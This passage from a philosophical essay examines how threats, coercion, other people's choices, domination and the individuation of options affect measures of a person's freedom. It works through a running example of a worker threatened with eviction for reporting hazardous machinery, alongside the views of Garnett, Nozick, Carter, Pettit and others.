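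The eviction affects her empowerment only if it changes what she can do later. Suppose she would have four new plans in the second year if she kept her home, but only two if she were evicted. If every plan led to a different ending, she would have 16 possible two-year futures (4 bits) without the threat and 14 (3.81 bits) with it. She would lose the same amount if a flood destroyed her home whenever she reported, because empowerment doesn't depend on whether anyone intended the loss. If the employer were bluffing, she would have the full 4 bits, even if she believed the threat and never dared to report.

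## Whether a threat removes an option

Philosophers have disagreed since Hobbes about whether a threat removes an option or only makes it worse. The employer's threat to evict Mira lowers her empowerment only to the extent that eviction would later limit what she can do. Counting only the futures open to her without punishment is much stricter, because it removes reporting the machinery (R) from her set.

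### From Hobbes to conjunctive freedom

Hobbes held that people lose liberty only when something outside them physically stops them from moving, as Garnett (2022) explains in *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty*. Someone who obeys the law out of fear could have disobeyed, so fear does not reduce his liberty. Steiner likewise denies that threats or offers reduce liberty. On his view, Mira is therefore free to do R. The view fits cases of defiance. If Mira reported the machinery and lost her home, it would be odd to say that reporting had never been open to her. But the view implies that a mugger who demands "your money or your life" takes no liberty from his victim, which few people accept.

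The political theorist Felix Oppenheim avoided that result by defining someone as unfree to do something if other people would either prevent it or punish it. But this gives two different facts the same name. Locking Mira in her room and threatening to evict her would both make her unfree to report, but only locking her in would make her unable to report.

J. P. Day, Carter and Kramer look instead for something the threat physically prevents. In Garnett's example of their idea, I may be free to go to the park today and free to go to the beach today, but not free to do both if they are far away in opposite directions. The freedom to do both is a conjunctive freedom, and having each freedom separately doesn't guarantee it. Likewise, the mugger's victim can keep his wallet or stay unhurt, but not both. On this view, Hobbes missed this loss of freedom because he considered actions one at a time.

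Philip Pettit holds that a threat removes the original option. According to Garnett's *Coercion* (2018), Pettit distinguishes options by the features that matter to the person choosing. "Report" and "report and lose my home" are then different options, and the threat replaces the first with the second. Garnett regards this as a disagreement only about which option the threat prevents. But it affects the count, because replacing an option leaves the number of options unchanged, while the "without punishment" condition removes R without replacing it.

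### Mira's plans over two years

Suppose Mira chooses one of her four plans this year and one next year. Every plan succeeds, and she can repeat a plan or switch to any other. Without a threat she has 4 × 4 = 16 two-year plans. Now suppose her employer would certainly evict her for reporting, and that without her rooms her only choice next year would be the job in the next town (T). She could no longer follow a report this year with her present job (K), nursing (N) or a second report, which removes three two-year plans and leaves 13.

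| What the threat removes | Plans left |
|---|---|
| Nothing, until the employer acts on it (Hobbes, Steiner) | 16 |
| The combinations that eviction would prevent (Day, Carter, Kramer) | 13 |
| Every plan that includes reporting | 9 |

The last figure is 3 × 3 because removing R leaves three choices in each year. This probably excludes too many plans. One of the seven missing plans is T followed by R, and once Mira has moved to the next town, the employer has no rooms to take from her. Restoring that plan brings the count to 10.

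Threats are rarely certain to be carried out. If eviction would follow with probability 0.8, the expected conjunctive count is 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 16 = 13.6. If the employer is bluffing, the count is 16.

The conjunctive count measures what a punishment would prevent, which is a poor guide to how frightening it is. A threat to fine Mira an amount she could easily afford would leave all 16 plans. A threat to kill her would leave 12, only one fewer than the threat of eviction, because she could no longer report and then move to the next town. A longer horizon would widen the gap between death and eviction, but the count would still leave out what makes the threat effective. Joel Feinberg proposed measuring the pressure directly, by how unwelcome the person finds the demand and the penalty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* notes the awkward result that someone with a dire fear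 of being patted on the back could then count as coerced by the threat of a pat.

A threat can even increase a person's options. In one of Garnett's cases, a prisoner has spent so long in jail that the outside world terrifies her. During a riot, another inmate threatens to beat her up unless she escapes, so she does. She has lost the option of staying safely in jail, but counting her options would show a large gain, even though she acted under coercion.

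### Coercion that prevents nothing

Garnett accepts that conjunctive freedom explains what is wrong with most threats, but argues that someone can be coerced without losing any option. In Garnett's Heart Chip case, A implants a device in B's heart that can kill B at the press of a button, and uses it to make B obey A's every whim. After five years the chip fails, but nobody notices, and they go on as before for another five years. In the second period A no longer prevents B from doing anything, because B could refuse and live. If freedom were only the absence of prevention, the malfunction would have freed B completely, yet B still serves A for fear of death.

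One reply is that ignorance now prevents B from refusing. Garnett answers with an example of Kramer's, in which a kidnapper forgets to lock the shed where he has left Kathy. She believes the door is locked and never tries it. Kramer says she is free to leave and merely fails to use her freedom. On his account, ignorance limits freedom in proportion to how hard it is to overcome, and Kathy could overcome hers by turning the knob. B could likewise overcome ignorance by disobeying once.

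Defining agency by the futures a person can foresee seems to handle Heart Chip better, but it doesn't distinguish a real threat from an imagined one. B can't foresee refusing and surviving, so that future is missing from B's set in both periods. It would also be missing if B had imagined the chip and A had never threatened anyone. The count would then be just as low as under the real threat, even though no one would be controlling B.

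In Garnett's other main case, Brain Chip, A makes no threat but secretly uses a chip to change B's motives, so that B, who had a 99% chance of choosing x, now has a 99% chance of choosing y. Carter and Kramer both say that brainwashing can make people less free. Garnett argues that this claim conflicts with their principles. Preferring apples doesn't prevent anyone from taking an orange, and a supremely virtuous person is still free to behave badly. If preferences aren't obstacles, then implanted ones aren't either. Coming from another person doesn't make a preference an obstacle, because other people's good arguments also change what we want.

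Brain Chip is less convincing than Heart Chip. If A monitors B constantly and would use the chip again whenever B leaned towards x, then B can't do x however the attempt begins, and Kramer could fairly call that prevention. That reply fails if A changes B's preference once and then leaves B alone, a kind of control that no count of B's options would reveal.

Garnett's 2018 article adds an argument from defiance. Suppose the employer would carry out his threat. Mira has then lost the same three plans whether she keeps quiet or reports anyway, but only if she keeps quiet has he bent her will to his. What matters, Garnett argues, is subjection to a foreign will, which has three conditions when it works by rigging someone's options:

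- The person acts because she believes it is her only way to avoid something sufficiently bad.
- Someone else has deliberately made this true, or made her believe it, in order to get her to act that way.
- The two of them don't have the same reason for wanting her to do it.

Mira's silence would meet all three conditions, since she wants to keep her home and the employer wants to hide the machinery. A threat to pour her tea down the sink would fail the first. Handing a painkiller to someone in agony fails the third if both people only want the pain to stop, so it isn't coercion.

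Garnett concludes that being unprevented and being uncoerced are separate goods, and that a free person needs both. Serena Olsaretti similarly distinguishes freedom from voluntariness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that a bluff may leave someone as free as before, but that he doesn't act voluntarily if he complies because he sees no acceptable alternative. Heart Chip is strong evidence for a distinction of this kind. When the chip fails, a count of what B can actually do rises, as it should, but B's subjection to A doesn't change.

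### Worse off than what?

Robert Nozick's article "Coercion" (1969) showed that it is often hard to tell who is making a threat. Roughly, Nozick held that P coerces Q into not doing something if P, aiming to stop Q, credibly says that doing it will have a consequence that makes it less desirable than not doing it, and Q holds back partly for that reason. But sellers also attach an unwelcome consequence to not paying, since customers who don't pay get nothing.

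The usual way to tell a threat from an offer is to compare the outcome the recipient likes less with a baseline. A robber's victim who keeps her valuables gets hurt, which is worse than an ordinary walk home, so the robber is making a threat. A customer who doesn't buy a holiday is no worse off than before, so the travel agent is making an offer.

The baseline could be what would normally have happened or what other people owe the recipient. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* calls these the statistical and the moral baseline, and uses an example from Nozick to separate them. A slave owner beats his slave every morning. One day he says he won't beat the slave the next morning if, and only if, the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to treat him.

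Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which makes the proposal here a threat. Michael Gorr objected that if preferences matter when the two baselines disagree, they should also matter when the baselines agree. But workers might prefer to be paid for doing nothing, and then an employer who threatened to sack anyone who did no work would be coercing them.

According to Axio's *The Edge Cases of Coercion* (2025), a proposal is coercive when refusing it leaves the target worse off than the status quo. In Nozick's slave example, the slave is already beaten daily, so refusing the owner's task would leave him no worse off. The test would therefore wrongly treat the owner's proposal as a mere offer.

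Alan Wertheimer defends a moral baseline, on which a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave someone worse off than she ought to be. The threat coerces her only if she has no reasonable choice but to give in. This account handles the slave case, but it creates a problem for measuring option sets, as two of Garnett's cases show. In each, a customer urgently needs medicine and a pharmacist asks for $50. One pharmacist runs a private business and charges a fair price. The other works for a public service that provides the medicine free, and wants the money for himself. Each customer can have the medicine or keep the $50, but not both. On the moral baseline, only the corrupt pharmacist coerces his customer, because only that customer had a right to free medicine.

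If coerced options don't count, identical sets of futures have different sizes depending on who has a right to what. That may be acceptable in a theory of justice, but anyone justifying rights by how much agency they protect would need to decide who has which rights before measuring that agency.

Offers raise the opposite problem, because they add options but may still be coercive. Garnett imagines someone in extreme poverty who accepts $1,000 for a kidney, far below its market price, because he sees no other way to avoid starvation. The offer gives him one more option, but Garnett says the buyer still coerces him, in the sense of subjecting him to a foreign will. Garnett says this would be true even at a price of a million dollars, although the deal would then be harder to call exploitative.

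David Zimmerman counts an offer as coercive only if the person making it is also keeping the recipient from something better. His example is an employer who offers starvation wages to someone stranded on an island while preventing anyone from building a boat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the coercion then lies in blocking the boats rather than in offering the job. This reading suits a measure of option sets, since such a measure counts the blocked boats as a loss and the job as a gain. Offering to buy a poor man's kidney isn't coercive by itself on this reading, but the measure still reflects his poverty, because he had few options before the offer.

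### Laws, natural costs and disapproval

If punishment removes futures, punishment that is just removes them too. A penalty for drunk driving would reduce a driver's agency the way the threat of eviction reduces Mira's. A moral baseline avoids this result because nobody has a right to drive drunk.

Anderson (2008), in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, argues against building morality into the definition of coercion. A policeman who threatens to shoot an armed robber is using much the same technique as the robber. States also claim the right to stop private groups from using that technique, even for good ends, so we need to recognise coercion before deciding who may use it. Axio takes a similar position, accepting coercion that people have agreed to in advance, that defends someone, or that makes up for earlier harm, while still calling it coercion.

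A law that removes some options can also create others, so it need not leave people with fewer overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the threat of prison makes it impossible to steal and also stay out of jail, but makes it possible to accumulate and trade property. An effective law against evicting workers who report hazards would benefit Mira in a similar way. It would take an option from her employer and restore three of her plans on the conjunctive count, or seven if the threat had removed every plan with R.

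Like empowerment, the conjunctive count makes no distinction between an eviction and a flood that destroys Mira's home. Anderson gives a reason to treat the two differently. Coercers choose their targets, look for weaknesses and can change their demands, and giving in may make them stronger. The flood won't demand more next year because Mira stayed silent this year. The employer might threaten to evict her for training as a nurse, which would put plans at risk that have nothing to do with reporting. Counting only the threats he has made so far therefore understates the difference between him and the flood. (Power that someone holds without using it is a further matter.)

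Social disapproval can also close options. John Stuart Mill thought that laws against unpopular opinions worked mainly by strengthening the stigma attached to them. He also thought that being unable to earn a living silences people who depend on others' goodwill as effectively as prison. *The Edge Cases of Coercion* counts economic and reputational harm as coercion when someone uses it to gain compliance. If every local employer refuses to hire Mira after she reports, each for their own reasons, she loses the same jobs as she would in an organised boycott meant to silence her. A conjunctive count would record the same loss in both cases, but a rule against punishment would record only the boycott. *Axiocracy*, an overview of Axio's political ideas, accepts even thousands of people cutting ties with someone at once, as long as nobody threatens third parties to make them join in.

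The same dispute arises over markets. In 1923 the legal theorist Robert Hale argued that private property is pervasively coercive because the state enforces owners' right to exclude everyone else. *Are markets coercive?* (2026) replies that people also have an enforceable right to exclude others from their bodies, so by Hale's reasoning, someone who refuses to donate a kidney coerces the patient who needs it. The article also rejects the libertarian view that only violations of rights are coercive and that voluntary exchange therefore never is. That view assumes that existing rights are just, so it can't be used to show that they are.

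*Are Markets Coercive?*, the author's summary of the article, proposes a two-stage approach. The first stage identifies coercion as a matter of fact, by whether state-backed power restricts someone's options. The second judges how serious the coercion is, which in the article depends on how important the lost options are, what alternatives remain, and how direct the compulsion is. By these criteria, coercion is much more serious in a company town with one employer than in a competitive labour market with a safety net. Mira's position is close to that of a worker in a company town because her employer is also her landlord, although the job in the next town gives her some protection.

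The first stage seems too narrow, because a mugger coerces people without any institution behind him. The second stage makes the importance of coercion depend partly on the options people still have. Axio's definition instead uses coercion to decide which options count.

### The circularity objection

*Defending Agency* (2025) proposes to measure agency by capacities, resources, available choices and the absence of coercion. *Axiocracy* keeps Axio's definition of coercion as a credible threat of actual harm, and says that actual harm must involve a loss of agency. So to measure Mira's agency, we need to know whether the employer is coercing her. That depends on whether eviction would harm her, which depends on whether it would reduce her agency, so the reasoning is circular. *Axiocracy* also defines harm as non-consensual and consent as uncoerced, which creates a second circle because coercion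 is itself defined by harm.

A circular definition can still give a clear answer if only one answer is consistent with it, but this definition sometimes allows two. Suppose that, instead of threatening eviction, the employer says he will get Mira barred from nursing if she reports the machinery. The nursing school dislikes bad publicity and says it will stop her from reporting if she enrols.

If we assume that nursing (N) is part of her agency, losing it would be a harm, so the employer's threat is coercive and R drops out of her set. Losing R would then not be a harm, so the school's threat is not coercive and N stays in, as we assumed. But if we instead assume that R is part of her agency, the same reasoning removes N and keeps R. Her set could be {K, T, N} or {K, T, R}, and the definition doesn't determine which.

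The natural way to avoid the circularity is to count physically reachable futures first, without mentioning coercion. If both threats are certain to be carried out, Mira loses only the two plans that combine nursing and reporting, so she can reach 14 of her 16 two-year plans. We can then define harm as a reduction in that count, and coercion as a credible threat of such harm to gain compliance, so coercion depends only on the first count. Both threats are coercive by this test. To count the plans free of coercion, we can remove every plan that includes nursing or reporting, which leaves four.

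This solution doesn't supply a baseline. If the employer evicted all his tenants every January, he could offer to spare Mira in return for her silence, and refusing would leave her with no fewer reachable plans than she normally had. Nozick's slave is in the same position. In his case, a count of later actions could also miss the harm of a beating, since one that causes no lasting injury may not prevent him from doing anything afterwards.

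We could fix the second problem by describing futures in more detail, so that working in pain and working without pain are different futures. But then pouring away someone's tea also removes a future. To distinguish the beating from pouring away the tea, we would have to judge how bad each one is, and the measure was meant to avoid such value judgments.

The number of reachable plans is still worth recording alongside the number free of coercion. Under the original threat of eviction, Mira has 13 reachable plans, nine of which don't involve reporting. A worker who has no way to report, but can choose freely among the other three options each year, has nine plans on both counts. If we recorded only the plans free of coercion, the two would appear to have equal agency, although Mira could still defy her employer and report the machinery.

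## Options that depend on what other people do

To measure Mira's options, we have to know or assume what other people can do, and perhaps what they will do. If the other applicant for the training place withdraws, Mira's chance of nursing (N) goes from 50% to 100%, and her proportional count of safe options rises from 2.5 to 3, even though her skills, savings and wishes haven't changed.

### Game forms

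When a person's options depend on what others do, economists describe the situation with a game form, which lists the people involved, the strategies open to each, and the outcome of every combination of strategies. A game form leaves out people's preferences, and adding them turns it into a game.

Bervoets (2006), in *Freedom of Choice in a Social Context*, explains why a list of one person's options can't measure his freedom when outcomes also depend on other people. A man relaxes by walking in a forest at weekends, until a new law lets his neighbours hunt there. He can still take the walk, but now he might be shot. Listing "a walk without hunters" and "a walk among hunters" as separate options doesn't solve the problem, because his neighbours decide which one he gets. Similarly, if a country that allowed only traditional medicine lets doctors practise modern medicine too, patients may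 live longer, although only the doctors have gained options.

Braham (2004), in *Freedom, Power, and Success*, uses game forms to measure a specific freedom as the probability that a person succeeds if she tries. Everyone else either goes along with her attempt or opposes it, and the rules of the situation determine which groups of supporters are sufficient. Let S be the group in favour, and p(S) the probability that exactly this group forms. Mira's freedom to train as a nurse is then

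(Σ p(S) over sufficient groups that include Mira) / (Σ p(S) over all groups that include Mira).

Suppose the other applicant withdraws with probability 0.2. The head of the nursing school would choose between the two applicants, and independently prefers Mira with probability 0.5. If Mira applies, there are four possibilities:

| | Head prefers Mira | Head prefers the other applicant |
|---|---|---|
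| He withdraws | Mira gets the place (0.1) | Mira gets the place (0.1) |
| He applies | Mira gets the place (0.4) | Mira doesn't (0.4) |

Mira's freedom to train is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.6. It would be 0.5 if he were certain to apply and 1 if he were certain to withdraw.

Braham uses groups because sometimes no individual is responsible for preventing an action. Suppose someone needs the consent of at least two of her three colleagues, and all three refuse. If any one had agreed, she would still be one short, so no colleague prevents her single-handedly. Carter defines a person as unfree to do something if another agent prevents her from doing it. Unless "agent" can mean a group, that definition doesn't count her as unfree, even though she can't act. On Braham's measure, her freedom is 0.896 if each colleague independently agrees with probability 0.8.

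The measure considers only cases in which the person makes an attempt. Otherwise, as Braham notes, dragging someone to Downing Street and making him hold a placard would count as increasing his freedom of expression. But conditioning on attempts can mislead if people tend to try when they expect to succeed. If Mira applied only in years when she had heard that nobody else would, every application would succeed and the formula would give 1, even though an application in an ordinary year would have only a 60% chance of success. The probabilities should describe what would happen if she tried, whatever her usual reasons for trying.

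What others do may also depend on what they expect the agent to do. Sher (2015), in *Evaluating Allocations of Freedom*, gives the example of a shared bicycle. When one member wants it, there is a 1/6 chance that somebody else wants to ride it, but a 1/3 chance that it is missing, because people hide it in their rooms to be sure of having it later. Each member can therefore reach any destination with probability 2/3, whereas an owner could be certain of having the bicycle. Sher uses the term "equilibrium menu" for the outcomes a person can achieve given how everyone else actually behaves. This menu depends on more than the rules of sharing. A more trusting group with the same rules would hide the bicycle less, so each member would have more freedom.

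*Measuring Freedom in Games* (Rommeswinkel, 2021) also takes behaviour into account, measuring freedom by the mutual information between people's strategies and their outcomes. Suppose Mira is equally likely to apply for a nursing place or stay in her present job, and she keeps the job if her application fails. The mutual information is 0.31 bits if she has a 50% chance against one other applicant, and 1 bit if that applicant withdraws and she is guaranteed the place.

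### The best case and the worst case

Bervoets disagrees with Sher about whether other people's behaviour should matter. If my neighbours' tastes change but everyone's options stay the same, he sees no reason to say that my freedom has changed. He therefore ranks game forms without probabilities, using two deliberately crude rules. The Max rule compares the best outcome a person could get in each game form. The MaxMin rule takes the worst outcome that others could produce after each of her strategies and compares the best of these, which is the most she can guarantee herself.

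Four axioms lead to Max:

- If nobody has more than one strategy in either of two game forms, the one whose outcome she prefers gives her at least as much freedom.
- If having only strategy x would be strictly worse for her than having her present strategies, adding x to them makes no difference.
- Giving another person extra strategies never reduces her freedom.
- If limiting another person to strategy x would be strictly worse for her than leaving his present strategies alone, adding x to them doesn't increase her freedom.

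Replacing the last two axioms with their opposites leads to MaxMin. Under the new axioms, giving another person extra strategies never increases the agent's freedom, and adding a strategy x doesn't reduce it if limiting the other person to x would have been strictly better for the agent.

In Bervoets's example, a non-smoker is pleased when smokers can enjoy themselves in moderation but can't enjoy a meal in a room full of smoke. The Max rule ranks a restaurant with a smoking area above one that bans smoking, because the other customers might smoke moderately. The MaxMin rule ranks it lower, because they might smoke heavily.

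Both rules are too extreme when applied to Mira, who ranks nursing first and the job in the next town (T) second. Max assigns her the value of nursing whether or not anyone else may apply. MaxMin assigns her only the value of T if another person may apply and win, even if he almost certainly won't. Bervoets considers MaxMin more acceptable but agrees that both rules depend on a single outcome and treat other people's freedom as always good or always bad for the agent. He suggests looking for rules that add up the values of all the outcomes.

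He also points out that other people can change which strategies a person has, as well as the results of those strategies. A surgeon may enable a disabled patient to walk, and a careless driver may take that ability away from someone else. Representing this requires a game form that unfolds over time, with a new set of strategies after each move.

### Ten people and one way out

A person can be free to do something only because other people don't do it. The philosopher G. A. Cohen imagined ten people in a locked room. Any one of them could unlock the door with a key, but only that person could get out before the door closed for good. Nobody tries to leave. Each person is free to leave, since nobody would stand in the way, but they are not free to leave as a group. Cohen compared them to workers under capitalism, who might each be able to escape wage labour only because few others try.

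Adding up individual freedoms misses this restriction on the group. While nobody else tries to leave, each prisoner would succeed with probability 1, so the total is 10, the same as if the door were open. If all ten rushed for the key with equal chances, each would succeed with probability 1/10 and the total would fall to 1. The total depends on how many prisoners try to leave, but the lock restricts the group in both cases.

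Counting joint outcomes shows how much Cohen's door restricts the group. With an open door, each of the ten people can leave or stay, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. With Cohen's door there are only 11, because either nobody leaves or exactly one person does. The individual scores can still be correct, and a prisoner needs her own probability to judge whether she can get out. But someone deciding whether to replace the door needs to know what the group can do together.

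### Power that nobody uses

Mira's employer could evict her even if he has never threatened to. Philip Pettit, Quentin Skinner and other writers in the republican tradition hold that she is unfree even if he is kind and leaves her alone. They call her condition domination, which means being subject to someone's power to interfere at will, whether or not he uses it. Their standard example is a slave who can do as she likes, but only because her master chooses not to interfere.

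Moen (2024) explains in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off* that Pettit extends Berlin's argument about the contented slave. Pettit thinks that if people can't make themselves free by wanting less, they also can't do so by flattering whoever has power over them.

Carter and Kramer reply that an ordinary measure of freedom already accounts for unused power through the probability that someone will use it. Over two years, Mira has 16 plans if she is sure of her rooms. Suppose her employer would evict her after the first year with probability e, whatever she did while living there, and that an evicted worker can do only T in the second year. If eviction were certain, she would have seven plans: the four that begin with T, and one each beginning with K, N and reporting the machinery (R). Her expected number of plans is therefore 16 − 9e, which is 15.91 if the chance of eviction is 1% and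 11.5 if it is 50%.

If flattery reduced the chance from 50% to 1%, this count would credit her with almost complete freedom. Carter and Shnayderman (2018), in *The Impossibility of “Freedom as Independence”*, explain why the liberal view doesn't have to reach that result. A finer count would include plans in which she stops flattering her employer and still keeps her home, and those plans remain unlikely to succeed. Similarly, in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Understanding Freedom as Independence* (2016), an office manager hints that a worker who wants promotion should wash the manager's car every weekend. Washing the car may secure the promotion, but it doesn't give the worker the option of being promoted without washing it.

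Republicans answer that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere with her at will, however unlikely he is to do it. Carter and Shnayderman accept that the republican and liberal views differ here, but only in a very strange case. A master would have to decline to free his slave, yet be extremely unlikely to interfere with her whatever she did, to sell her, or to die without arranging her release. On the liberal view, such a slave could be almost as free as anyone else. Carter and Shnayderman add that she would have no reason for the constant fear that makes domination so troubling.

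Kramer also objects that nobody can rule out the possibility of oppressive power, since some group might one day seize control of even the best-run republic. If the mere possibility of such power makes people unfree, nobody is free to do anything. Republicans can exclude many everyday dangers, because they count only arbitrary power, and power is arbitrary only if its holder can use it with impunity. A passer-by with a knife doesn't dominate Mira if the law would punish him for stabbing her. But Carter and Shnayderman object that being stabbed takes away a person's freedom whether or not the attacker goes to prison.

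### Freedom as independence

List and Valentini (2016), in *Freedom as independence*, keep the republican demand for secure options but drop the condition about arbitrary power. On their view, a person is free to do something only if the relevant constraints are absent both in the actual situation and in a range of nearby possible ones. Just and unjust constraints both count, so we can judge how free people are without first deciding who has a right to interfere.

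Without the condition about impunity, the problem of everyday dangers returns. Carter and Shnayderman rewrite a passage in which List and Valentini describe a slave and his easy-going master, replacing them with an ordinary man, Mark, and his wife, who could stab him with a kitchen knife as he falls asleep. Whether Mark survives depends on her decision, just as the slave's activities depend on the master's. If this dependence makes the slave unfree to do anything, it does the same to Mark. Treating robustness as a matter of degree doesn't help, because Mark's options are about as robust as the slave's.

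We could separate the slave's case from the husband's by counting only permitted interference, since the law allows masters to restrain slaves but doesn't allow wives to stab husbands. Carter and Shnayderman reply that people are allowed to get in each other's way all the time. Mark's wife is allowed to get to the bathroom first, and his neighbour is allowed to mow the lawn while Mark is trying to sleep. To adopt this restriction, List and Valentini would also have to abandon their principle that any constraint needing justification counts.

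Moen traces these difficulties to a general trade-off. Protecting people against interference requires interfering with those who might interfere, for example by putting an electric fence around a house. A definition of freedom can count every act of prevention as a loss of freedom or demand strong protection, but nobody can satisfy both demands. Moen concludes that negative freedom is clearly possible and republican freedom may be, but that freedom as independence is impossible because it makes both demands in full.

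A version of Carter and Shnayderman's objection applies to MaxMin. If a game form includes everything other people could physically do, the worst outcome of almost every strategy is death. The rule then barely distinguishes a free citizen from a slave. It is useful only if we first decide which of other people's actions are too improbable to include, which reintroduces probability.

Probability also helps compare people living under the same law. List and Valentini discuss Joe, a white Christian insurance worker in rural South Dakota, whose government gained new powers under the US Patriot Act. Carter and Shnayderman compare him with Musa, a devout Muslim from Pakistan who is studying nuclear physics in the United States. Both men lose the same freedom if only the existence of the powers matters, but Musa loses much more if the chance of their use matters.

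For measuring an option set, the probability view seems better. It treats a kind master as less restrictive than a cruel one and still counts the risk that his mood will change. The difficulty is finding the probabilities. If nobody dares to report the machinery, nobody sees how often the employer evicts people who do, and a long record without evictions may reflect fear rather than kindness. Republicans may also have a different complaint, that nobody should have to depend on another person's goodwill, which could be justified even if the measured loss of options is tiny. (In Carter and Costella, Carter denies that republicans have found a third kind of freedom, alongside negative and positive freedom.)

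In the Oxford doctoral dissertation *Freedom and its Distribution*, Schmidt (2013) also rejects republican accounts and equates being free to do something with being able to do it. Someone who isn't free to do something may be either unfree or merely unable. She is unfree only if she would have had that freedom in a better distribution that was available and that another person could foreseeably have brought about. Suppose Mira loses the training place. She may be unfree to train if the school could easily have funded a second place and doing so would have produced a better distribution overall. If no better distribution was available, she is merely unable to train. On Schmidt's view, whether someone is free is a descriptive question, but whether she is unfree is partly a moral one, because it depends on which distributions are better.

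### Scoring a whole society

Schmidt scores individuals first and then asks how society should distribute freedom among them, arguing for a principle that combines maximisation with fairness. *Agency* instead gives the whole society a single score, K, which comes from imagining every possible combination of goals, one for each person. For each combination, everyone acts so as to make their own goal as likely as possible. The result is a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could do better by changing strategy alone. The score of the combination is the product of everyone's chances of success at that equilibrium, and K is the sum of these products:

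K = Σ P(g₁) × P(g₂) × … × P(gₙ).

Suppose society consists of Mira and the other applicant, and each may want either nursing or their present job.

| Mira's goal | His goal | Chances of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present job | Present job | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| Nursing | Present job | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| Present job | Nursing | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| Nursing | Nursing | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 |

K is 3.25, and a second training place would raise it to 4. The whole gain comes from the case where both people want to be nurses, so K reflects the kind of conflict in Cohen's room.

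The product of people's chances of success is higher when those chances are more even, if the average stays the same. If two people have chances of 0.9 and 0.1, the product is 0.09, but if both have a chance of 0.5, it is 0.25. If anyone has no chance, the score for that combination of goals is zero, however well everyone else does. Goals that help others, such as becoming a doctor, raise other people's chances, while a goal such as getting to work as fast as possible by driving recklessly lowers them.

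*Agency* describes the product of people's chances of success as the measure of an outcome in which everyone succeeds, which is correct only if their successes are independent. When Mira and the other applicant both want the one place, the product is 0.25, but the chance that both get it is 0, so K should be 3. In Cohen's room, if each person wants either to leave or to stay and those who want to leave have equal chances, the products add up to about 27.6. The true chances that everyone succeeds add up to 11, the number of possible joint outcomes.

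*Agency* also says that the product builds in non-domination, since a combination of goals scores 0 if one person is certain to fail. But the score doesn't depend on whose goal fails. If the employer wants to evict Mira and she wants to keep her home, one of them must fail. The product is 0 if he can evict her at will, and also 0 if the law protects her completely. Tossing a coin between them would score 0.25, which is higher than the score for secure housing. A law protecting tenants could still raise K through other combinations of goals.

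K isn't always well defined, even for small groups, because a game can have several equilibria and the formula doesn't specify which one to use. Suppose two friends want to meet at either the station or the café but can't communicate. If both go to the station, neither can do better by switching, so this is an equilibrium, and the product is 1. It is also an equilibrium for each to toss a fair coin, but then the product is 0.25.

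Nobody could calculate the sum for a real society. If 20 people each have four possible goals, there are 4²⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion, and each requires solving a separate game. For ten million people with only two possible goals each, the number of combinations is about three million digits long. *Agency* acknowledges that K can't be computed directly for any real society and proposes it as a target for studying toy systems and asking which institutions might approximate it.

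## What counts as one option

Every measure so far starts from a list of options or goals that somebody drew up. Splitting the job in the next town into 13 outcomes, one for each locker, doubled Mira's empowerment.

How we list options can also change who counts as freer. Lena can get to work on a blue train, a red train or a green train, and Tom can take a blue train or drive. If we count trains of different colours as different options, Lena has three options and Tom has two, but if we count them as one option, Lena has one and Tom still has two. The cardinality rule works equally well with either list, so we can't say who is freer until we decide whether a difference in colour alone makes a train a separate option.

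Economists usually let whoever applies the rule decide what counts as one option. Cote sees this as an advantage, because the right level of detail depends on the question. Someone comparing freedom of speech in two countries can list "criticising the government" as one option without listing every sentence that would do it. But Cote concedes that such a list reflects a judgement about which differences matter. Carter wanted units that don't depend on such judgements.

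### Carter's units of action

*The Measurement of Pure Negative Freedom* (Carter, 1992) argued that critics who call freedom unmeasurable had not looked closely enough at how to individuate acts, or say where one act ends and another begins. Carter's later book discusses three ways in which the number of acts could be infinite.

One problem in counting options is that a single movement can be described in indefinitely many ways. A driver who puts her arm out of the window moves her arm, extends it into the open air and signals a turn. The philosopher Alvin Goldman treats these as three acts, because the movement has three different properties, and more descriptions would add more acts. Carter instead follows Donald Davidson, who holds that every act is identical with some movement of the body. On this view, the driver has done one thing, which we can describe in three ways.

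Movements can also be subdivided indefinitely, because between any two positions of the driver's arm there is another where she could have stopped. Carter's grid of equal cells deals with this, since two movements count as different only if they pass through different cells.

The last difficulty is that an act's effects have further effects, with no natural place to stop counting. If we counted only bodily movements and ignored their effects, someone who can start an avalanche by clapping her hands would be no freer than someone whose clap only makes a noise. Carter includes foreseeable effects and weights each movement by how much space and time it and those effects would occupy, so the clap that starts an avalanche counts for far more.

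Different movements may have nearly the same effects. A person who can fire a gun with either hand can send the bullet along much the same path, and Carter counts the region the two paths share only once. He uses this rule to explain why variety matters. A shop with 21 brands of washing powder doesn't offer three times as much freedom as a shop with seven, because the first brand already lets customers wash their clothes. Another brand that works identically adds little more than the act of taking a different box off the shelf.

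The rule can sensibly count the red train as a separate but very small option. Suppose a journey on the blue train and its effects would fill 100 cells. If the red train would fill 98 of the same cells and 2 new ones, it adds 2, whereas a car that would fill 90 new cells adds 90.

Kramer noticed that this explanation conflicts with Carter's formula, which adds up combinations of actions that a person can perform together. As Garnett explains, washing one's clothes appears in one combination with buying Persil and in another with buying Daz, so the formula counts it twice. Carter replied that he would like to think the formula was at fault.

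The main problem, which a better formula wouldn't remove, is that overlap in space and time is a poor guide to similarity. Cote compares an Italian town where every affordable restaurant serves pizza or pasta with a cosmopolitan city that has the same number of restaurants. Two pizzerias at opposite ends of the town occupy different places, while the city's Thai and Korean restaurants may be next door. Conversely, someone sitting at a computer can watch a film, mark essays or play chess. These activities have little in common, but the person hardly moves during any of them. The same problem affects the trains. If the red one leaves ten minutes after the blue one, the passenger's two possible journeys may share no cells until both would have ended, in which case the red train adds almost as much as a car would.

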